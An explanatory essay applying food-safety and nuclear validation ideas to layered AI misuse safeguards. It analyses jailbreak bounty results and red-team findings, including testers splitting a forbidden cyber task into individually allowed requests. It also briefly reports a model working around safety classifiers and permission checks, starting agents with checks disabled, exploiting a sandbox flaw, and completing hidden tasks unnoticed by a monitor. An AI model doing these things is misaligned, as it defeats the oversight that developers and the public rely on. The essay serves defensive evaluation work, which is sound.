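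A classifier's miss rate on a test set, like the failure rate of the relief valve alone, measures only one part of the system. The miss rate leaves out routes that bypass the classifier, requests that time out and flags that the service fails to act on. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers are.

### What the layers share

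The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as multiple component failures with shared root causes. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, looks for both a shared cause and a mechanism that connects the components to it. Buying different equipment removes only some of these connections. The NRC notes that emergency generators from different manufacturers still tend to share an environment and maintenance practices.

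An AI pipeline has several such causes.

| Shared cause | How several layers can fail together |
|---|---|
| Training data | The examples contain no attacks of a new kind, so every classifier trained on them may miss it |
| Base model | Classifiers built from the same model misread the same language or disguise |
| Constitution | A hazard missing from the list is missing from every classifier's training |
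| Serving infrastructure | One faulty release disables the input filter, the probe and the output classifier |

Anthropic's probe and text classifiers share at least some of these. Cunningham and colleagues trained both on the same kind of synthetic data. In the experiments that compared them, they also labelled the probe's training examples with scores from another text classifier, so the probe could have learned that classifier's mistakes. The lower correlation shows that reading activations helps despite this overlap. It wouldn't satisfy a LOPA reviewer, who would want to know how both layers handle an attack that is missing from their shared training data.

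A provider can also change several layers unintentionally. In 50 of 112 batches in Yang's study, one judge's answers came from a different model version than Yang had requested. In 36 of those batches, only the record of which model answered each call revealed the switch. If two layers request their model by the same general name, one unannounced update can change both.

Shared infrastructure limits how much protection extra layers can add. The five independent classifiers that would match a pasteuriser might all be connected by the same software. If a fault in that software switched them all off for one minute a day, about one attack in 1,400 would get through, assuming that attacks arrive evenly over the day. A sixth classifier on the same software would make almost no difference.

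Controls outside the model share fewer of these causes of failure. The restricted database login and the identity checks described earlier would keep working even if every classifier misread the same request. An identity check can still fail if an account is stolen, but disguising the request would not defeat it.

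## Validating and verifying the whole pipeline

Counting joint misses tests the layers but not the rest of the plan, such as how often staff run the planted cases or how quickly they respond when a batch fails. Codex Alimentarius requires two checks on the whole plan. Validation is done before use and establishes whether the plan could control the hazard if everyone followed it. Verification is done during use and establishes whether people follow the plan and whether it works. A plan can pass either check and fail the other. The coding assistant's team might run its classifier as planned for a year with a threshold that was too lenient from the start, or it might have a sound plan and not notice that someone had switched off the tool-call check.

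### Why testing the parts isn't enough

Under Codex, a company should validate its hazards, critical control points, limits, control measures, monitoring, corrective actions, verification and records together. The coding assistant's plan from the earlier sections would fail this validation even if every part of it worked.

About 100 harmful requests a day reach the output classifier. It misses 5 of them, and the team accepts up to 10 misses a day. Staff run the planted cases every six hours and send all traffic to the fallback model when a batch fails. If a fault disables the classifier just after a successful batch, the service releases about 25 harmful answers before the next batch reveals the fault. The day's total is then far over the limit, even though the classifier met its specification until the fault and the planted cases and the fallback worked as designed.

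The team can tolerate only about 75 minutes a day without a working classifier. It could add 20 planted cases every ten minutes, because a classifier that has stopped working misses all of them. The team can keep running the batch of 1,000 every six hours, since that batch is meant to detect slower decline. If the miss rate doubles from 5% to 10%, only about one extra harmful answer gets through in six hours.

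Testing one part by itself also can't show whether traffic reaches it. A tool-call check could pass every test and still not apply to an agent that runs without it. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. In rare cases the model worked around safety classifiers or a broken permission check, and in very rare cases it started other agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic says they served the user's task rather than any goal of the model's own.

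### A test programme

The first four steps below belong to validation and the next three to verification. The last sends the team back to the start.

1. Test each layer on its own, with the same range of attacks as the planted cases and with harmless requests that resemble attacks. These tests are cheap and catch gross faults early. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that a team that relies only on synthetic tests can overfit to them, so it should keep some attacks that the developers never see.

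2. Attack the whole pipeline. People and automated attackers should use every route that customers have, with the real software, thresholds and account limits, and they should see refusals as a real attacker would. The team has to define a successful attack beforehand. Otherwise the result can end in an argument about definitions, like the one that SecurityWeek reported when Anthropic disputed a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5. The test environment needs checking too. One of Anthropic's outside testers saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox and read files outside it.

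3. Remove one layer at a time, on a private copy of the service. If 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed against the full system and 12 succeed without the probe, the probe alone stops two. It may be redundant, or someone may have connected it wrongly. Replaying old attacks can understate a layer's value, though, because the people who wrote them may have avoided methods that the layer would catch. The attackers should therefore also get time to adapt to the reduced system.

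4. Run the system in shadow deployment, where it scores real traffic but nobody acts on its verdicts. This measures false alarms and computing load under real conditions. The American meat inspectors make a similar division. According to Food Safety Magazine, a company first designs safety into the process and then validates the process as it actually runs. Because a shadow system refuses nobody, however, users don't rephrase their requests and attackers don't adapt.

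5. Plant test requests in live traffic. They should come from ordinary-looking accounts on every route, so that they pass through the same software as everyone else's. The service needs a way to recognise and discard the answers, but the classifiers must not be able to see the mark.

6. Drill the corrective actions. Codex expects companies to hold field trials of their recall procedures and to change the procedures when a trial goes badly. The coding assistant's team could disable the classifier on a test copy without warning the staff on duty, then time how long they take to switch to the fallback model. It could also hide a known attack in the logs and see whether the search finds it.

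7. Review the records. Codex has reviewers read the monitoring results and the account of each deviation, including its cause and what happened to the product. For the assistant, a useful check compares two independent counts. If the billing system shows ten million answers and the classifier's log shows 9,998,000 scores, 2,000 answers went out unchecked.

8. Revalidate after a change to the model, a classifier or an interface.

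The table suggests how much to repeat.

| Change | What it can break | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New or updated model | Probe thresholds, refusals, the estimate of the hazard itself | All |
| Retrained classifier | False positive rate, overlap with the other layers' misses | 1 to 4 |
| New app, interface or cloud partner | Coverage | 2, 5 and 7 |
| Faster text generation | Time available to check streamed text | 2 and 6 |
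| New policy on what to allow | Labels in every test set | 1, 2 and 4 |

Anthropic's August change to Fable 5's biology classifier falls under two of these rows because the company changed which uses count as benign and retrained the classifier.

### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

Cunningham and colleagues ran the best-documented test of a complete system on their final design, a probe followed by a text classifier. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to get weapons information. They found no attack that worked on all eight test questions, but they did find one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five. That attack took 30 hours to develop.

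The 0.05% refusal rate given earlier for this system comes from shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. It is slightly higher than the preceding two-stage cascade's 0.036%, but that figure comes from a week of live use, when users could react to refusals.

The table compares this result with the one for the older system with separate input and output classifiers. It also gives exact 95% intervals, which assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution.

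| | Older system | Production system |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 695,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per million attempts | 18.7 | 5.1 |
| 95% interval, per million | 10.0 to 32.0 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

To find the upper limit for the production system, let $\mu$ be the number of vulnerabilities that a test of this size would reveal on average. The chance of finding one or none is

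$$e^{-\mu}(1+\mu)$$

The chance of finding at most one, $(1+\mu)e^{-\mu}$, falls to 2.5% when $\mu$ rises to 5.57, which is 28.1 per million over 198,000 attempts. The chance of finding at least one, $1-e^{-\mu}$, falls to 2.5% when $\mu$ drops to 0.025, or 0.1 per million.

The intervals overlap between 10 and 28 per million. Two intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so it helps to compare the systems directly. The production system received 22% of the attempts. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have had a 22% chance of turning up in the production system, and there would have been about a 15% chance of finding one or none there. The new system's rate could plausibly be anywhere from under a hundredth of the old one's to 1.8 times as high.

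Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because they assume that the attempts were independent. The participants made nearly two attempts a minute, so most attempts must have been variations on an earlier one. Successes can be related too. If the older system's 13 vulnerabilities came from four ideas, each reworked about three times, the test contains only four independent discoveries, and the older system's interval widens to about 5 to 48 per million.

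The rules also changed between the two tests. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with the grading criteria, to practise on, which probably made participants more effective. It raised the top reward to $35,000 but cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. This may have discouraged participants from reporting attacks that answered six or seven questions, which still count as high-risk. The two systems also protected different models.

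The results are therefore better evidence about cost than about strength. Nothing in the test suggests that the much cheaper production system is weaker, but we don't know whether it is four times as strong, as the two rates imply.

A bounty programme can also miss what more determined attackers would find. In 569,000 bounty queries against the two-stage cascade, no single attack got answers to all the questions. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Total effort matters too, because 1,000 people who each spend two hours trying to break a public service put in more time than the whole production test.

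### Outside tests of Fable 5

Before launching Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran a bounty programme in which participants found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. This doesn't rule out a fairly high discovery rate. If participants found one every 330 hours on average, they would still find none in 1,000 hours about 5% of the time.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test, though Anthropic doesn't say how far it got. An hour of testing by a specialist team is clearly more useful than an average hour in a bounty programme, so the two results don't conflict. A longer test by AISI would have been more informative than another thousand hours of bounties.

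Another partner sent single requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests, whether or not they used one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Such a test is necessary to check that old attacks no longer work, but it provides little evidence about new ones.

None of these tests revealed the narrower bypass that the Amazon researchers found and that led to the model's suspension. The bounty tested whether anyone could defeat the safeguards across a whole range of tasks, while the Amazon technique drew out a few specific answers. A validation plan has to specify which of these counts as failure, because a test designed for one can easily miss the other.

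The favourable verdict mentioned earlier came from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has no stake in Anthropic's sales. But Anthropic reported it to the public without the number of attempts or the success rate, so readers can't compare it with the bounty or AISI's result.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it reported that the classifiers flagged every harmful example in its own coverage test. The perfect score is reassuring, but it means the test can't show whether the next version is better. Fable 5.1 also blocked far less defensive coding than Fable 5.

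Part of that change comes from a new policy. It allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where attackers more often have to look. An answer that would have counted as a miss for Fable 5 can therefore be correct for Fable 5.1, so the team has to relabel its test sets before comparing the two.

The 400-turn automated attacker described earlier did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. Anthropic had removed two tasks from this test and added seven since its previous report. It then ran the revised test on all four models in the comparison, eight times each. Without those reruns, a difference between the models could have reflected the new tasks.

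Three outside companies tested Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak and no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | Automated attacker, 24 code scenarios and 200 questions | No working exploits, useful answers to two dual-use questions |

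Gray Swan's attacker got no useful answers to the 100 plainly harmful questions in its set of 200. With only 100 questions, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%.

The most instructive result came from Trajectory Labs, which reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that in one, Fable 5.1 had only identified and repaired a flaw, which the policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that the policy allows individually. Six of these sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got a working exploit, with a less capable model supplying the critical steps.

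The classifiers made no mistake on any individual request in the ten sessions, but at least four sessions are doubtful when judged by the hazard, which is substantial help with a cyberattack. How much those four matter depends on what Fable 5.1 contributed. Anthropic says only that it expects less capable models to do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. Giving the weaker model the same four tasks without Fable 5.1, and with the same amount of human effort, would settle the question.

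Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Critical is the top level of its draft scale, so this does not rule out jailbreaks of high severity, the next level down.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an upgraded model, again with cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public version. The results for Fable 5.1 don't carry over automatically, because the model behind the safeguards has changed. The new version also generates text up to 30% faster and has an optional mode that speeds up generation by as much as 2.5 times. If a service streams text immediately and a check takes a fifth of a second, 20 tokens reach the user before the check finishes at 100 tokens a second, and 50 do at 250 tokens a second. A service can avoid this by holding text until the check finishes, but it may lose some of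 the extra speed.

### Making the argument explicit

Test results don't say how much evidence is enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have long required safety cases from nuclear sites and offshore oil installations. For the coding assistant, a short version could run as follows:

1. At most 100 harmful requests a day reach the output classifier and the tool-call check.
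2. These checks miss about 5% of them.
3. Every answer and command passes through one of the checks.
4. If a check fails completely, the team switches to the fallback model within 75 minutes.
5. The service therefore releases at most about ten harmful answers or commands a day, which the team accepts.

Steps 2 to 4 match tests in the programme. The first claim is the weakest because it depends on an estimate of how many people attempt misuse and how many of them the earlier layers stop. Attacks that every layer failed to recognise can't be counted from logs. If 1,000 harmful requests a day reached the checks, about 50 would get through even if the other claims were true, and this would not be apparent from the classifier's test results alone.

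*Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*, published by AISI in 2025, sets out five steps for developers: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe the plan for them, collect evidence that they are sufficient, plan how to reassess them after launch, and justify why the evidence and reassessment plan are enough. The first step requires the developer to set a standard before seeing the results. Anthropic skipped the equivalent step when it set classifier thresholds from a refusal rate. The fifth step corresponds to validating the whole HACCP plan.

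*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort it takes to evade its safeguards. The developer feeds that estimate into a model of how much the effort deters misuse, and keeps updating the result after launch. This approach suits AI better than claiming that the safeguards stop every attack. Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5 was to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Testing that aim requires measuring how long attackers take to find a jailbreak and how long the developer takes to notice and repair it. Red-teaming estimates only the first, and drills help with the second.

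Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same form, although its most detailed argument concerns misaligned models rather than misuse. It contains eight numbered claims, several with subclaims, and a list of the argument's limitations. This structure let Anthropic specify which claims Mythos 5.1 affected when it released the model. One was that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In a test of whether a model could carry out a hidden task unnoticed, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, succeeded 15% of the time in both settings against an older monitor. Anthropic judged that the claim was not significantly weaker, and a reader who disagrees can identify the specific claim in dispute.

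A safety case's structure doesn't make its argument sound. The company that writes the case usually wants to launch the product and can leave out a hazard as easily as any HACCP team can, so someone else has to look for missing claims.

### Who does the checking

Codex Alimentarius says that the person who monitors a control point and takes corrective actions should not also verify that work. The verifier can still be a colleague from another department, and Codex mentions outside experts mainly for work that a company can't do itself. Food companies are also subject to government inspection, but few AI providers face anything similar.

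Anthropic ran most of its tests of Fable 5.1 itself and contracted outside companies for others. Contracted testers bring fresh ideas, but the developer decides whom to hire, how long they get and what appears in the system card. Government institutes don't depend on the developer for income, but they still need its permission to test. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the UK's AISI received no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, although similar American organisations did. AISI had come closest to a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in June, but Anthropic left it out of pre-release testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1.

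A June 2026 US executive order asks AI companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The order divides the testing among several national security organisations. After Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic promised designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, as well as access to the safeguards. Access to the safeguards matters because testers who have only the model can measure the hazard but can't tell whether the pipeline controls it.

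Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits begin in 2028. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to undergo audits. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with some exceptions.

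An auditor can establish whether the company ran its planted cases, investigated its deviations and repeated its tests after each change. This verifies that the company followed its plan, but a company with a weak plan could still pass. To judge the plan itself, the auditor would also need to red-team the pipeline or commission someone who can.

A yearly audit is also slow for this industry. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months, each with a different model behind the safeguards. By the time an annual auditor arrives, most of the systems under review will have been replaced, so the auditor has to rely on records. Anthropic keeps most traffic for only 30 days, which would leave about a twelfth of the year's conversations to review. The company can keep the results of planted cases, daily counts of scored and unscored answers, and deviation reports for much longer, because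 these need not contain anything a customer wrote.
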